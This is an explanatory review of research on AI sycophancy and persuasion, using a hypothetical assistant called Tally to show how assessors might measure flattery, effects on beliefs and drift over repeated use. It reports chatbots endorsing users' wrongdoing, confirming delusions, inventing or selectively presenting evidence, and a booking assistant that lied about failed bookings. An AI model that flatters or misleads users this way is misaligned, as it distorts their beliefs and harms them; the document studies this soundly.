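The conversation before the test message also matters. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* describes an experiment, not yet peer-reviewed, with a simulated user called Lee who gradually came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. The researchers sent test messages to five models with no conversation history, some history or a long history. They rated GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro as high-risk. The DelusionEval test (Stanford, 2026) uses 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots.

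The same method would work for Tally, which remembers a year of conversations. The assessor could ask the same question from a new account, one with a month of complaints about regulation, and one with a year of them. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

Even the newest models often fail multi-turn tests. In *FIGS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed about 27% of 390 sycophancy conversations and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 42%. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 49.2% and GLM 5.3 failed 55.1%. Most of Astra's failures were mild, and 12 of its conversations received the most severe score, compared with 81 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results come from test conversations, so they don't show how often the models flatter people in everyday use.

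### Personal dilemmas where the user is at fault

Much of the advice people ask for has no answer that an assessor can look up. Tests of factual claims miss what Cheng (2025) calls social sycophancy, which means affirming users' actions, perspectives or self-image.

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes how Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. In the most popular reply, a user explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

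A model could reasonably disagree with some of the Reddit users' verdicts. But the models also endorsed the actions in 47% of 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful behavior, which included forging signatures and lying. That result is harder to attribute to Reddit users being harsh.

For Tally, the assessor could write dilemmas about paid work. In one, a translator might miss a deadline, blame the client and ask whether she should demand full payment. Several people should judge each dilemma independently beforehand, and the assessor should drop any they disagree on.

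### Agreement and flattery inside the model

A system can praise users while correcting them, or endorse their mistakes without praising them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, presented at the EMNLP language-processing conference in October 2026, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that models also represent these behaviours differently. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, repeating the error is sycophantic agreement. Agreeing with a user who says the answer is 6 is warranted agreement, and telling a user "you are brilliant" is flattery.

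The researchers recorded a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation in examples without it from the average in examples with it. The result is a direction, which they could add to the activations to strengthen the behaviour or subtract to weaken it:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

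In Qwen3-30B, changing sycophantic agreement this way moved its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the model's layers, while neither of the other behaviours moved by more than about 1 point on average. The behaviours were less separate elsewhere. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing or reducing flattery moved its rate by 38.8 points but also moved the rate of another behaviour by 7.9 points.

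Most of the evidence comes from simple arithmetic and factual questions. The agreement results mostly held for harder questions and longer conversations, but the researchers had no realistic test of flattery. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also found three modes of sycophancy that were distinct inside the model but produced very similar text. If these results hold more widely, an update that stops Tally from calling every question excellent might leave it just as likely to endorse Mara's mistakes.

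### What mitigations cost

The easiest way to reduce sycophancy is to add an instruction. In a study published in ACM AI Letters on 30 September 2026, Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations with eight models, using 16 scenarios based on real patients with delusions. According to the French technology site Clubic, a system prompt that told models not to endorse users' statements merely to please them reduced confirmation of delusions by 73.8%. Having the models also check each reply for sycophancy before sending it increased the reduction to 77%, but added a step to every reply. The study involved no real patients, and since every scenario concerned delusions, it couldn't show whether the same instruction would make a model doubt people who were right.

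*FIGS* included conversations in which validation was warranted, to test whether prompts that reduce sycophancy also make models withhold warranted validation. A prompt emphasising facts cut Claude Fable 5.1's sycophancy failures from 49.2% to 7.3%, but its failures to give warranted validation rose from 2 to 14 of 109 conversations. The same prompt cut GLM 5.3's sycophancy failures from 55.1% to 16.2%, with a smaller and statistically uncertain rise in failures to validate. Another prompt kept failures to validate at or below 1.8% in all four models *FIGS* tested it on, so at least some of the rise comes from poor wording.

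Changing how a model is trained can address the cause more directly, but it can also hide the problem. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety examples, which improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When they tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

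Making a system less warm may help, though many users would dislike it. In a 2026 Nature study reported by Clubic, Oxford researchers trained five models to sound more empathetic, and the models became nearly 40% more likely to support users' false beliefs. When the researchers instead trained three of the models to sound colder, those models generally kept or improved their accuracy. Tally's company would have to decide whether to accept losing some users who prefer the warmer version.

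### Catching a system that just disagrees more

A system that contradicted everyone would do very well on many sycophancy tests, because it would never give in to a false objection or excuse a user who was at fault. Each test therefore needs matching cases in which agreement is the right response.

| Sycophancy test | Matching case |
|---|---|
| Users state opposite views | A user states a view that the evidence supports |
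| A user objects to a correct answer | A user corrects a wrong answer and gives evidence |
| A user repeats a false claim | A user repeats a true claim that the system first rejected |
| A user at fault asks for reassurance | A user in a similar dispute did nothing wrong |

The matching cases should look as similar as possible to the originals. If every user who is right writes calmly and every user who is wrong writes angrily, the system could pass by responding to tone. People should also check the scoring. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy hasn't evaluated whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

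Given the findings of Williams and colleagues, the assessor should then repeat the tests with different user profiles. One profile could describe a user who earns a third of her income through Tally and relies on its advice, and another could describe someone who uses Tally occasionally. Suppose Tally abandons 4% of its correct answers when occasional users object and 20% when dependent users do. If only 2% of users are dependent, the average is 4.3%, so reporting only the average would hide the 20% rate among people like Mara.

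## Measuring what sycophantic answers do to the user's beliefs

When Mara complained about paperwork, Tally's agreement may have made her surer that regulation is a bad idea, or it may have had no effect on her. Researchers test how such replies affect people by giving some a sycophantic system and others a different one, then comparing what they believe.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial products do, and the other disapproved of those actions.

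Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Those who had talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The gaps were larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points for how right they felt and 1.45 and 1.03 points for willingness to repair the relationship. People probably find it easier to change their view of a dispute they have no part in, so the live conversations are the better guide to a product like Tally.

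Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of participants who got the disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic ones. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the replies affected what people wrote to the other person as well as how they filled in a rating scale.

The experiments had no neutral group because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of each gap may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral AI, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, because affirmation and challenge may each have its own effects. An assessor who wants to know what Tally's agreement does to people needs a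 neutral version too. If the company is only deciding whether to replace the current Tally with a blunter one, comparing those two is enough.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers also told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but the researchers detected no difference in how much its replies changed their judgement. Mara could therefore say in a survey that she doesn't trust Tally much and still be influenced by its answers.

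### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments on political subjects with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated the views of one group, questioned those of another, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, with 1,019 people and GPT-5.

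The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones did the opposite. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, tested facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the person's view, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts caused most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. If Tally's company removed the compliments but left the one-sided facts, users might enjoy Tally less and be influenced just as much.

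The assessor needs to measure extremity separately, possibly as the distance from the middle of the scale. Suppose one user moves from 40 to 30 on the statement that the bill would hurt workers, and another moves from 60 to 70. The mean signed shift is zero, but both users are 10 points more extreme. The assessor also needs a control group, because extreme answers usually drift back towards the middle, which can hide a real increase in extremity.

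The results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) are less worrying. Across a range of tasks, including moral and financial decisions, a more sycophantic chatbot did not polarise people significantly more than the baseline. But the baseline may already have been fairly agreeable, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about the effects of agreement.

### What an ordinary chatbot does

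Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. Over three rounds, an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.1, showed participants more examples, and participants stated their guess and how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100.

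The researchers varied how GPT-5.1 chose its examples. The example 8-10-12 fits both the natural guess and the true rule, so it can't reveal that the guess is wrong, whereas 2-8-14 can because it fits only the true rule.

| How GPT-5.1 chose examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction about which examples to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
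| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

GPT-5.1 with no special instruction had much the same effect as the version instructed to confirm people's guesses. About 94% of its users failed to find the rule, yet on average they finished more confident than they began. Batista and Griffiths call the two versions statistically equivalent, but their test allowed for a difference of up to about 11 points in confidence, so one version could still be moderately worse than the other. Dropout may also have affected the comparison with random examples, since 16.1% of the group shown random examples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses GPT-5.1 confirmed.

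Results from a five-minute number puzzle may not hold for political opinions or quarrels with a partner. Still, an assessor should include the ordinary version of Tally as a separate group, rather than only compare a version told to flatter with one told to object. Where a question has a checkable answer, the assessor should also record whether users got it right, because a rise in confidence is a problem only if accuracy doesn't rise with it.

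### How much a confirmation is worth

It is possible to work out how far a confirmation ought to move somebody. Suppose Mara is undecided about whether the bill would cut translators' pay. She suggests to Tally that it would, and Tally agrees. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose an honest system confirms true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. Its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so Mara should go from even odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability.

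Now suppose half of Tally's replies agree with her whatever the facts are, and the other half are honest. It will confirm a true claim 90% of the time (50% plus half of 80%) and a false one 60% of the time (50% plus half of 20%). Its agreement should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which raises her confidence to 60%.

The difference grows with each confirmation. After five, a user who trusts Tally completely has multiplied her odds by 4 five times, giving 1,024 to 1. A user who correctly discounts Tally's answers has odds of about 7.6 to 1.

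| Replies that agree regardless | Each confirmation should multiply the odds by | Correct belief after five, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 99.9% |
| A quarter | 2.1 | 97.7% |
| Half | 1.5 | 88% |
| Three quarters | 1.2 | 70% |
| All | 1 | 50% |

Even 88% may be too high, because the calculation treats the five replies as independent evidence. If Tally is repeating one opinion in different words, Mara has received a single confirmation and should still be at 60%.

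Unlike agreement, an objection from Tally should change the user's beliefs as much as one from an honest system would. Half of Tally's replies always agree, so any objection comes from the honest half and should divide the odds by 4. One objection should therefore outweigh three agreements, and a user who enjoys the agreement and dismisses the objection is giving more weight to the weaker evidence.

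An assessor can estimate the 90% and 60% by submitting true and false claims as the user's own opinion and counting how often Tally agrees. The assessor can then measure how much Tally's agreement changes real users' beliefs. If people who start at 50% move to 75% on average after one confirmation, they are giving Tally's agreement far more weight than is justified.

### When the evidence follows the user's guess

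In the example, Mara could avoid the mistake by discounting Tally's agreement. Two groups of researchers have worked out what happens if she doesn't know to do this. Batista and Griffiths consider a perfectly rational user who tells a chatbot her best guess. A sycophantic chatbot replies with the kind of evidence she would see if her guess were true, but she assumes the chatbot is unbiased and that its evidence is drawn from the world as it is. She becomes more and more confident in her guess, although the evidence contains nothing new about the world.

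They also prove that a population of such users makes no progress on average. Suppose 100 users each think it 60% likely that the bill would hurt workers. In the model, about 60 of them guess that it would and 40 guess that it wouldn't. After enough rounds, each group is almost certain of its guess. The average belief is still about 60%, so an assessor who looked only at the average would miss the change.

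Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, let the user's stated view change as the conversation goes on. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view, choosing it in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure of a claim, she asserts it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
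3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what she just said, and will invent evidence if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

If a chatbot's reply happens to support a false claim, the user is more likely to assert that claim in the next round, which leads the chatbot to support it further. This happens even though the chatbot's replies are not aimed at convincing the user of anything in particular.

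The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

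Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still mention some truths and leave out others. This fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts caused most of the effect. Tally's assessor therefore has to check each statement about the bill for accuracy and also compare the facts Tally gives supporters with those it gives opponents.

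The simulated user starts at even odds and has no source of information except the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe her as an upper limit on how well people could resist, since she makes no errors of reasoning. That is true only for people in her position, and real users also read newspapers and talk to friends. The rate of spiralling also depends on what users believe at the start, and in the model it is lower for a user who already leans towards the truth. The simulations show that people don't have to be foolish or gullible to end up in a spiral, but they can't show how often this happens to real people.

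### Users who know about the sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. She was misled far less often, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still became almost certain of the false claim more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level the rate fell again, because constant agreement is easy to notice. A chatbot limited to true statements misled this user more than one that could make things up, probably because selective truth is harder to notice.

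But these failures must be rare if the user's model of the chatbot is right. If she starts at even odds, she can become 99% sure of a false claim in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. A warning would therefore be very effective if people responded to it as this user does.

People who notice a chatbot's sycophancy often don't become sceptical. In studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some did, but others accepted the sycophancy or even liked it. An assessor shouldn't assume that a notice in Tally's settings protects users without testing it. The test could show the notice to a random half of users and check whether Tally's agreement changes their beliefs less than it changes the other users' beliefs.

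### The case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked ChatGPT about pi because his eight-year-old son was studying it. He then spent three weeks convinced that he and the chatbot had made a mathematical discovery with consequences for world security. He warned security agencies about a threat that didn't exist. The Uruguayan newspaper El País, drawing on CNN's review of the chats, reports that ChatGPT gave him new arguments for the story whenever he had doubts, and described possible rejection by other people as resistance to a revolutionary idea. The story began to lose credibility when he took the claims to Google's Gemini.

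According to Chandra and colleagues, Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was being sycophantic but carried on anyway. His experience also resembles their model in that the chatbot supported ideas he had supplied. Gemini helped because it had no part in the earlier conversation, so its answer was better evidence than another confirmation from ChatGPT.

A case like this can show that something is possible. Brooks had a written record and acted on his belief to his own detriment, so he was probably not just playing along. The transcript can also show the order of events, which can suggest what to test. But nobody can rerun those three weeks with a less agreeable chatbot, so the case can't show that sycophancy caused the belief. It also can't show how common such episodes are, since reporters had good reason to choose a striking one.

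Larger collections have the same limitation. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. They also cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths, though these links don't prove that a chatbot caused any of them. In 2026 the Spirals project, connected with Stanford, analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. As El País points out, they had selected these people because of their bad experiences, so the figure doesn't measure how often such episodes happen among all users. It also needs to be compared with the rate in chats with people who come to no harm. If the two rates are the same, sycophancy alone wouldn't explain why these 19 people were harmed.

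To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need to follow a large random sample of users and assess them all in the same way. Suppose one Tally user in 1,000 developed a delusion. In an experiment with 840 people in each group, enough to detect an average shift of 3 points, there would be a 43% chance that nobody in the Tally group developed one. A small average shift is therefore almost no evidence that rare, severe harm is absent, and the assessor should report such harm separately and look for it in complaints, support requests and very long conversations.

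### Would people find agreement anyway?

People also choose newspapers and friends that agree with them. If Mara would otherwise have complained to a colleague who hates paperwork just as much, Tally may have had no additional effect on her beliefs. People do seem to want agreement from chatbots. Rathje and colleagues found that participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and Cheng and colleagues found that participants in live conversations were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic version.

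This objection can't account for the experimental results, because the researchers decided which chatbot each person got. But it is fair to ask what the chatbot replaces. Cheng and colleagues found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but much of their human comparison data came from strangers online. Friends are probably more forgiving than strangers, so the difference between Tally and the people Mara would otherwise ask may be smaller.

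There is still reason to think that sycophantic chatbots affect beliefs in ways that partisan media do not. Readers of a partisan newspaper can usually tell that it takes a side, but Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who mistake a repetition of their own view for an independent opinion will give it too much weight. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the effects of sycophancy were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

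To find out how much this matters for Tally, the assessor could ask users which of two versions they would choose, then randomly assign them to one version or to a third group that uses neither. The third group would discuss the bill with whomever they normally would. If the agreeable version strengthens beliefs only among people who wouldn't have chosen it, the harm in real use may be limited. If it strengthens beliefs among people who would have chosen it, and by more than their usual conversations do, people's preference for agreement makes the problem worse.

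### When people dismiss disagreement

Making Tally disagree more often may not help if users ignore it. University of Michigan researchers gave 482 US adults one of three dilemmas with no objectively right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. People made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and then read an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports that support made people more confident, but a challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence. People who read a challenge found the AI more machine-like and were less interested in using it again for similar conversations.

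The challenge may have had an effect even though the result wasn't significant. If the two groups were the same size, each had about 240 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.18 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a smaller drop. To show that agreement has a larger effect than disagreement, the researchers would also have to compare the sizes of the two changes directly.

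Disagreement did affect people's beliefs in other experiments. Rathje and colleagues found that disagreeable chatbots made people less certain about politics. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI, presented as either an AI or a person, tried to change people's minds. People argued back less when they thought it was an AI, and it persuaded them more. Tomaino proposes that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for their own view. When he and his colleague told people that the AI could change its mind, people argued more and the AI's advantage in persuasion shrank.

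The format may explain part of the difference. The people in Michigan read one response to a personal choice they had just made, while the other experiments used conversations, in which a chatbot can reply to a person's reasons. The subjects differed too, so this is only a guess. It is also possible that people need representative evidence more than contradiction, since in the number puzzle more than twice as many people found the rule from random examples as from examples chosen to contradict them.

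If Tally's company releases an update that makes Tally disagree with users more, the assessor should therefore test it on users before giving the company credit. One group could use the old version, another the update, and a third could use a version that gives the strongest evidence on both sides without taking a position. The assessor would check whether users' confidence comes closer to their accuracy on factual questions about the bill. They would also have to count the people who leave, because a user who quits Tally for a more agreeable assistant hasn't benefited from the update.

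## Tracking beliefs over repeated interaction

Mara has been talking with Tally for a year, but most experiments on AI persuasion involve a single conversation of a few minutes. To estimate how a year of conversations could change someone's beliefs, an assessor needs to know how much one conversation changes them and how much of that change remains when the next one starts.

### What one conversation does

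Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. In conversations that averaged nine minutes, a model tried to persuade each person to adopt a stance on one of 707 political issues. GPT-4.5 shifted people's views by about 10.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. A 200-word message by the same model shifted them by about 6.9 points, so the conversation itself added to the effect.

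The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. This instruction produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved political attitudes by about 14 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people recruited online by 4.7. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their average rose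 to 9.7 points, which wasn't a significant improvement.

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were very poor at noticing which persuaders had made things up.

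AI also got people to donate money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour after conversations that averaged seven minutes, but effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always match.

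In all these experiments, the AI had instructions to persuade. If Tally has no such instructions, a typical conversation with it could change people's beliefs much less.

### How much of the shift lasts

In the first of these studies, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, followed people for two months after an AI argued against conspiracy theories they believed, and reported a lasting reduction in belief. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last unusually well because someone who learns that a key piece of evidence is false has a reason to stay unconvinced, whereas people keep hearing new arguments on both sides of a policy.

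In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, recontacting the people from their comparison of AI with human persuaders. Roughly two thirds of those who had discussed politics answered, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, people got another £1 to divide, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, but it is the best evidence available on how long the effects of a single conversation last.

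A smaller study shows how easy it is to overstate the durability of attitude change. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue for legal kidney sales in a session of about four minutes. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own views. Eighteen weeks later, people who had talked with the AI were still about 0.3 points more favourable on a nine-point scale than at the start, while the control group's views had hardly changed.

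The thesis describes this as a lasting change, but the fair test is whether the AI group had changed more than the control group. The difference was statistically significant after one week, but not at seven or eighteen weeks. In a second experiment, with GPT-4o, it was no longer significant by one week. Only 85 people were left in the control group at eighteen weeks, so the results are consistent with either a small lasting effect or none.

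In Sheen's second experiment, people who remembered the conversation more vividly had shifted slightly more, but the shift was not linked to how accurately they remembered the argument. Mara may no longer be able to say what convinced her, so interviewing her about it is a weak test of whether Tally had any influence.

### How the shifts add up

Suppose each conversation moves a user 3 points towards the company's view, and a fixed share of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. Then:

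shift after a session = share that survives × shift after the previous session + 3

If 60% survives, the shift is 3 points after the first session, 4.8 after the second and 5.9 after the third. It eventually stops growing, because the user loses as much between sessions as she gains in each one. The level at which this happens is

limit = 3 ÷ (1 − share that survives)

With 60% surviving, the limit is 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 points. With 90% it is 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30.

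| Share surviving to the next session | After 1 session | After 4 | After 12 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 3 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15 |
| 90% | 3 | 10.3 | 21.5 | 30 |

Raising the surviving share from 60% to 90% quadruples the limit. To reach the same limit at 60%, each session would have to move the user 12 points instead of 3. The surviving share therefore matters more than the strength of any single conversation, although most experiments measure only the strength.

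The share of a shift that survives until the next session depends on how often people come back. If 40% of a shift survives a month and it fades at a constant rate, about 81% survives a week and 97% survives a day. With weekly sessions, the total shift would then level off at about 16 points. With daily sessions, the formula gives 100 points, the entire scale, which isn't believable. But it shows why an assistant that people use every day deserves more attention than an occasional survey chatbot.

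Shifts probably don't fade at a constant rate. If people lost 60% of a shift every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% of the AI's effect still remained. The comparison is rough because the two follow-ups used different models and different people. Perhaps most of a shift fades quickly and a small part stays. If 14% of each 3-point shift were permanent, each weekly session would leave about 0.4 points, which would add up to about 22 points in a year.

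That calculation assumes that the fiftieth conversation persuades as well as the first, which is doubtful. A system that persuades by making 37 claims in one conversation will soon have to repeat claims or make them up. There is also less scope to change the views of users who have already been persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. Many of their participants took part several times, but within a study they discussed a different issue each time.

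### What repetition could do besides adding up

Repetition could also change how people respond to each conversation. A claim that Mara has heard six times is familiar, and people tend to find familiar claims easier to believe. Sheen cites older research that didn't involve AI, in which repeating a message made its effect last longer. If repetition raises the retention rate as well as adding new shifts, the limit in the formula also rises.

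Growing trust, which can lead people to check an assistant less, may work in a similar way. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) cites research on AI advice in which people's earlier trust and reliance shaped their later trust and reliance.

Tally also remembers what Mara has told it, and could use this to choose arguments that suit her. The evidence that this would make it more persuasive is weaker than people often assume. In their study of 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation by giving models participants' initial views and reasons, and in some versions also training them on data about age, politics and other characteristics. Personalisation added about 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. But those models had only about as much information as a short questionnaire can collect, while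 Tally has a year of information about Mara, including what she worries about at night and which of its answers she ignored.

**Belief offloading** would be a deeper change. People already hand over mental work to tools, for example by saving phone numbers instead of memorising them. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue that people can hand over the forming of beliefs too. They set three conditions:

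- Uptake: the person comes to believe something at least partly because of how the AI put it or what it recommended.
- Formation: she then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- Integration: the belief lasts and keeps guiding her in other situations.

If Mara asks Tally when parliament votes on the bill, she has only saved herself a search. If she asks what to think of it, adopts the answer, signs a petition against the bill and still argues against it in the spring, she meets all three conditions. She meets them even if she feels throughout that she made up her own mind, because the first condition concerns what caused the belief, not what she noticed.

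Guingrich and colleagues also expect an offloaded belief to affect other beliefs connected with it. If Tally convinces Mara that regulation generally hurts the people it is meant to protect, she may also come to oppose a minimum wage, though Tally never mentioned it. A survey with questions only about the bill would not detect that change.

The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often any of this happens. Its conditions are also fairly easy to meet. A student who adopts a good teacher's view of a war and keeps it for life seems to meet them, and most people would see nothing wrong with that. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates and frames a belief rather than just passing on one that somebody holds, but teachers frame things too. For an assessor, it may matter more whether Mara could have found out what Tally left out, and whether she would change her mind if she did.

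### When users and systems reinforce each other

The user and the system can also influence each other. Mara complains about paperwork, and Tally stores the complaint. The next week, Tally mentions a story about a translator overwhelmed by forms. Mara reacts strongly, and Tally records that she cares about the subject. After a few months, a mild opinion of hers has become a regular topic of conversation. The previous section described simulations of such a spiral within one conversation, and memory would let it continue across many.

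The loop can also involve other users. If Tally's developers train the next version on conversations in which users already repeat what Tally told them, the new version will learn that this is what people think. It may then express the view to new users with more confidence. An assessor who compared Tally only with its current users would find that they agreed, and might conclude that Tally was just reflecting public opinion.

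*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) shows how people can make a system look right by adapting to it. In the experiment, participants could take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The AI had already made its prediction, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

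In the repeated version, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. The AI's "predictions" were fixed, always one box for one group and two for the other. People in the second group gradually took both boxes more often, while the first group's choices stayed about the same. That shift raised the overall share of correct predictions from 51% to 59%.

In the final round, 31% of the second group still took only one box, even though this had never paid them anything. In a separate experiment where a random device filled the box, 15% took only one box. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed about the same throughout. In the experiment, repeated interaction therefore changed what people did without a matching change in what they said they believed about the AI. The results may not apply to opinions, because the experiment used a puzzle about money.

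### What happened over several weeks

Talk2AI, a project by Carrillo and colleagues, comes closest to directly testing the effects of repeated conversation. It followed 770 Italian adults, each of whom had four weekly sessions with one of four models. Each person discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths, and kept to the same subject every week. After each session, they rated the strength of their original arguments from 1 to 100 and reported how much the conversation had changed their views.

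People who started out highly convinced mostly stayed that way for all four weeks, and typical conviction ratings moved by about 10 points or less from one session to the next. But many of the same people said that the conversations had changed their views to some degree. An assessor who relied only on these self-reports would conclude that the AI had considerable influence. Carrillo and colleagues take the reports to show that people felt influenced, and warn against reading them as evidence of a lasting change of belief.

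This result is reassuring, but the evidence is limited. The design described in the paper has no group that went without AI, so it is unclear how much conviction would have changed over the four weeks anyway. The platform also encouraged people to challenge the AI during the first three exchanges of each session by offering ready-made replies, such as one asking it to check whether it was sure. Few commercial products do that. A system that pushes one side for money might also have more effect than these assistants did.

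The title's claim that AI can persuade "only" susceptible people is stronger than the evidence. People who trusted AI more reported more change, and so did people with certain personality traits. But the researchers didn't vary trust, and people who trust AI may simply be more willing to say that a conversation influenced them.

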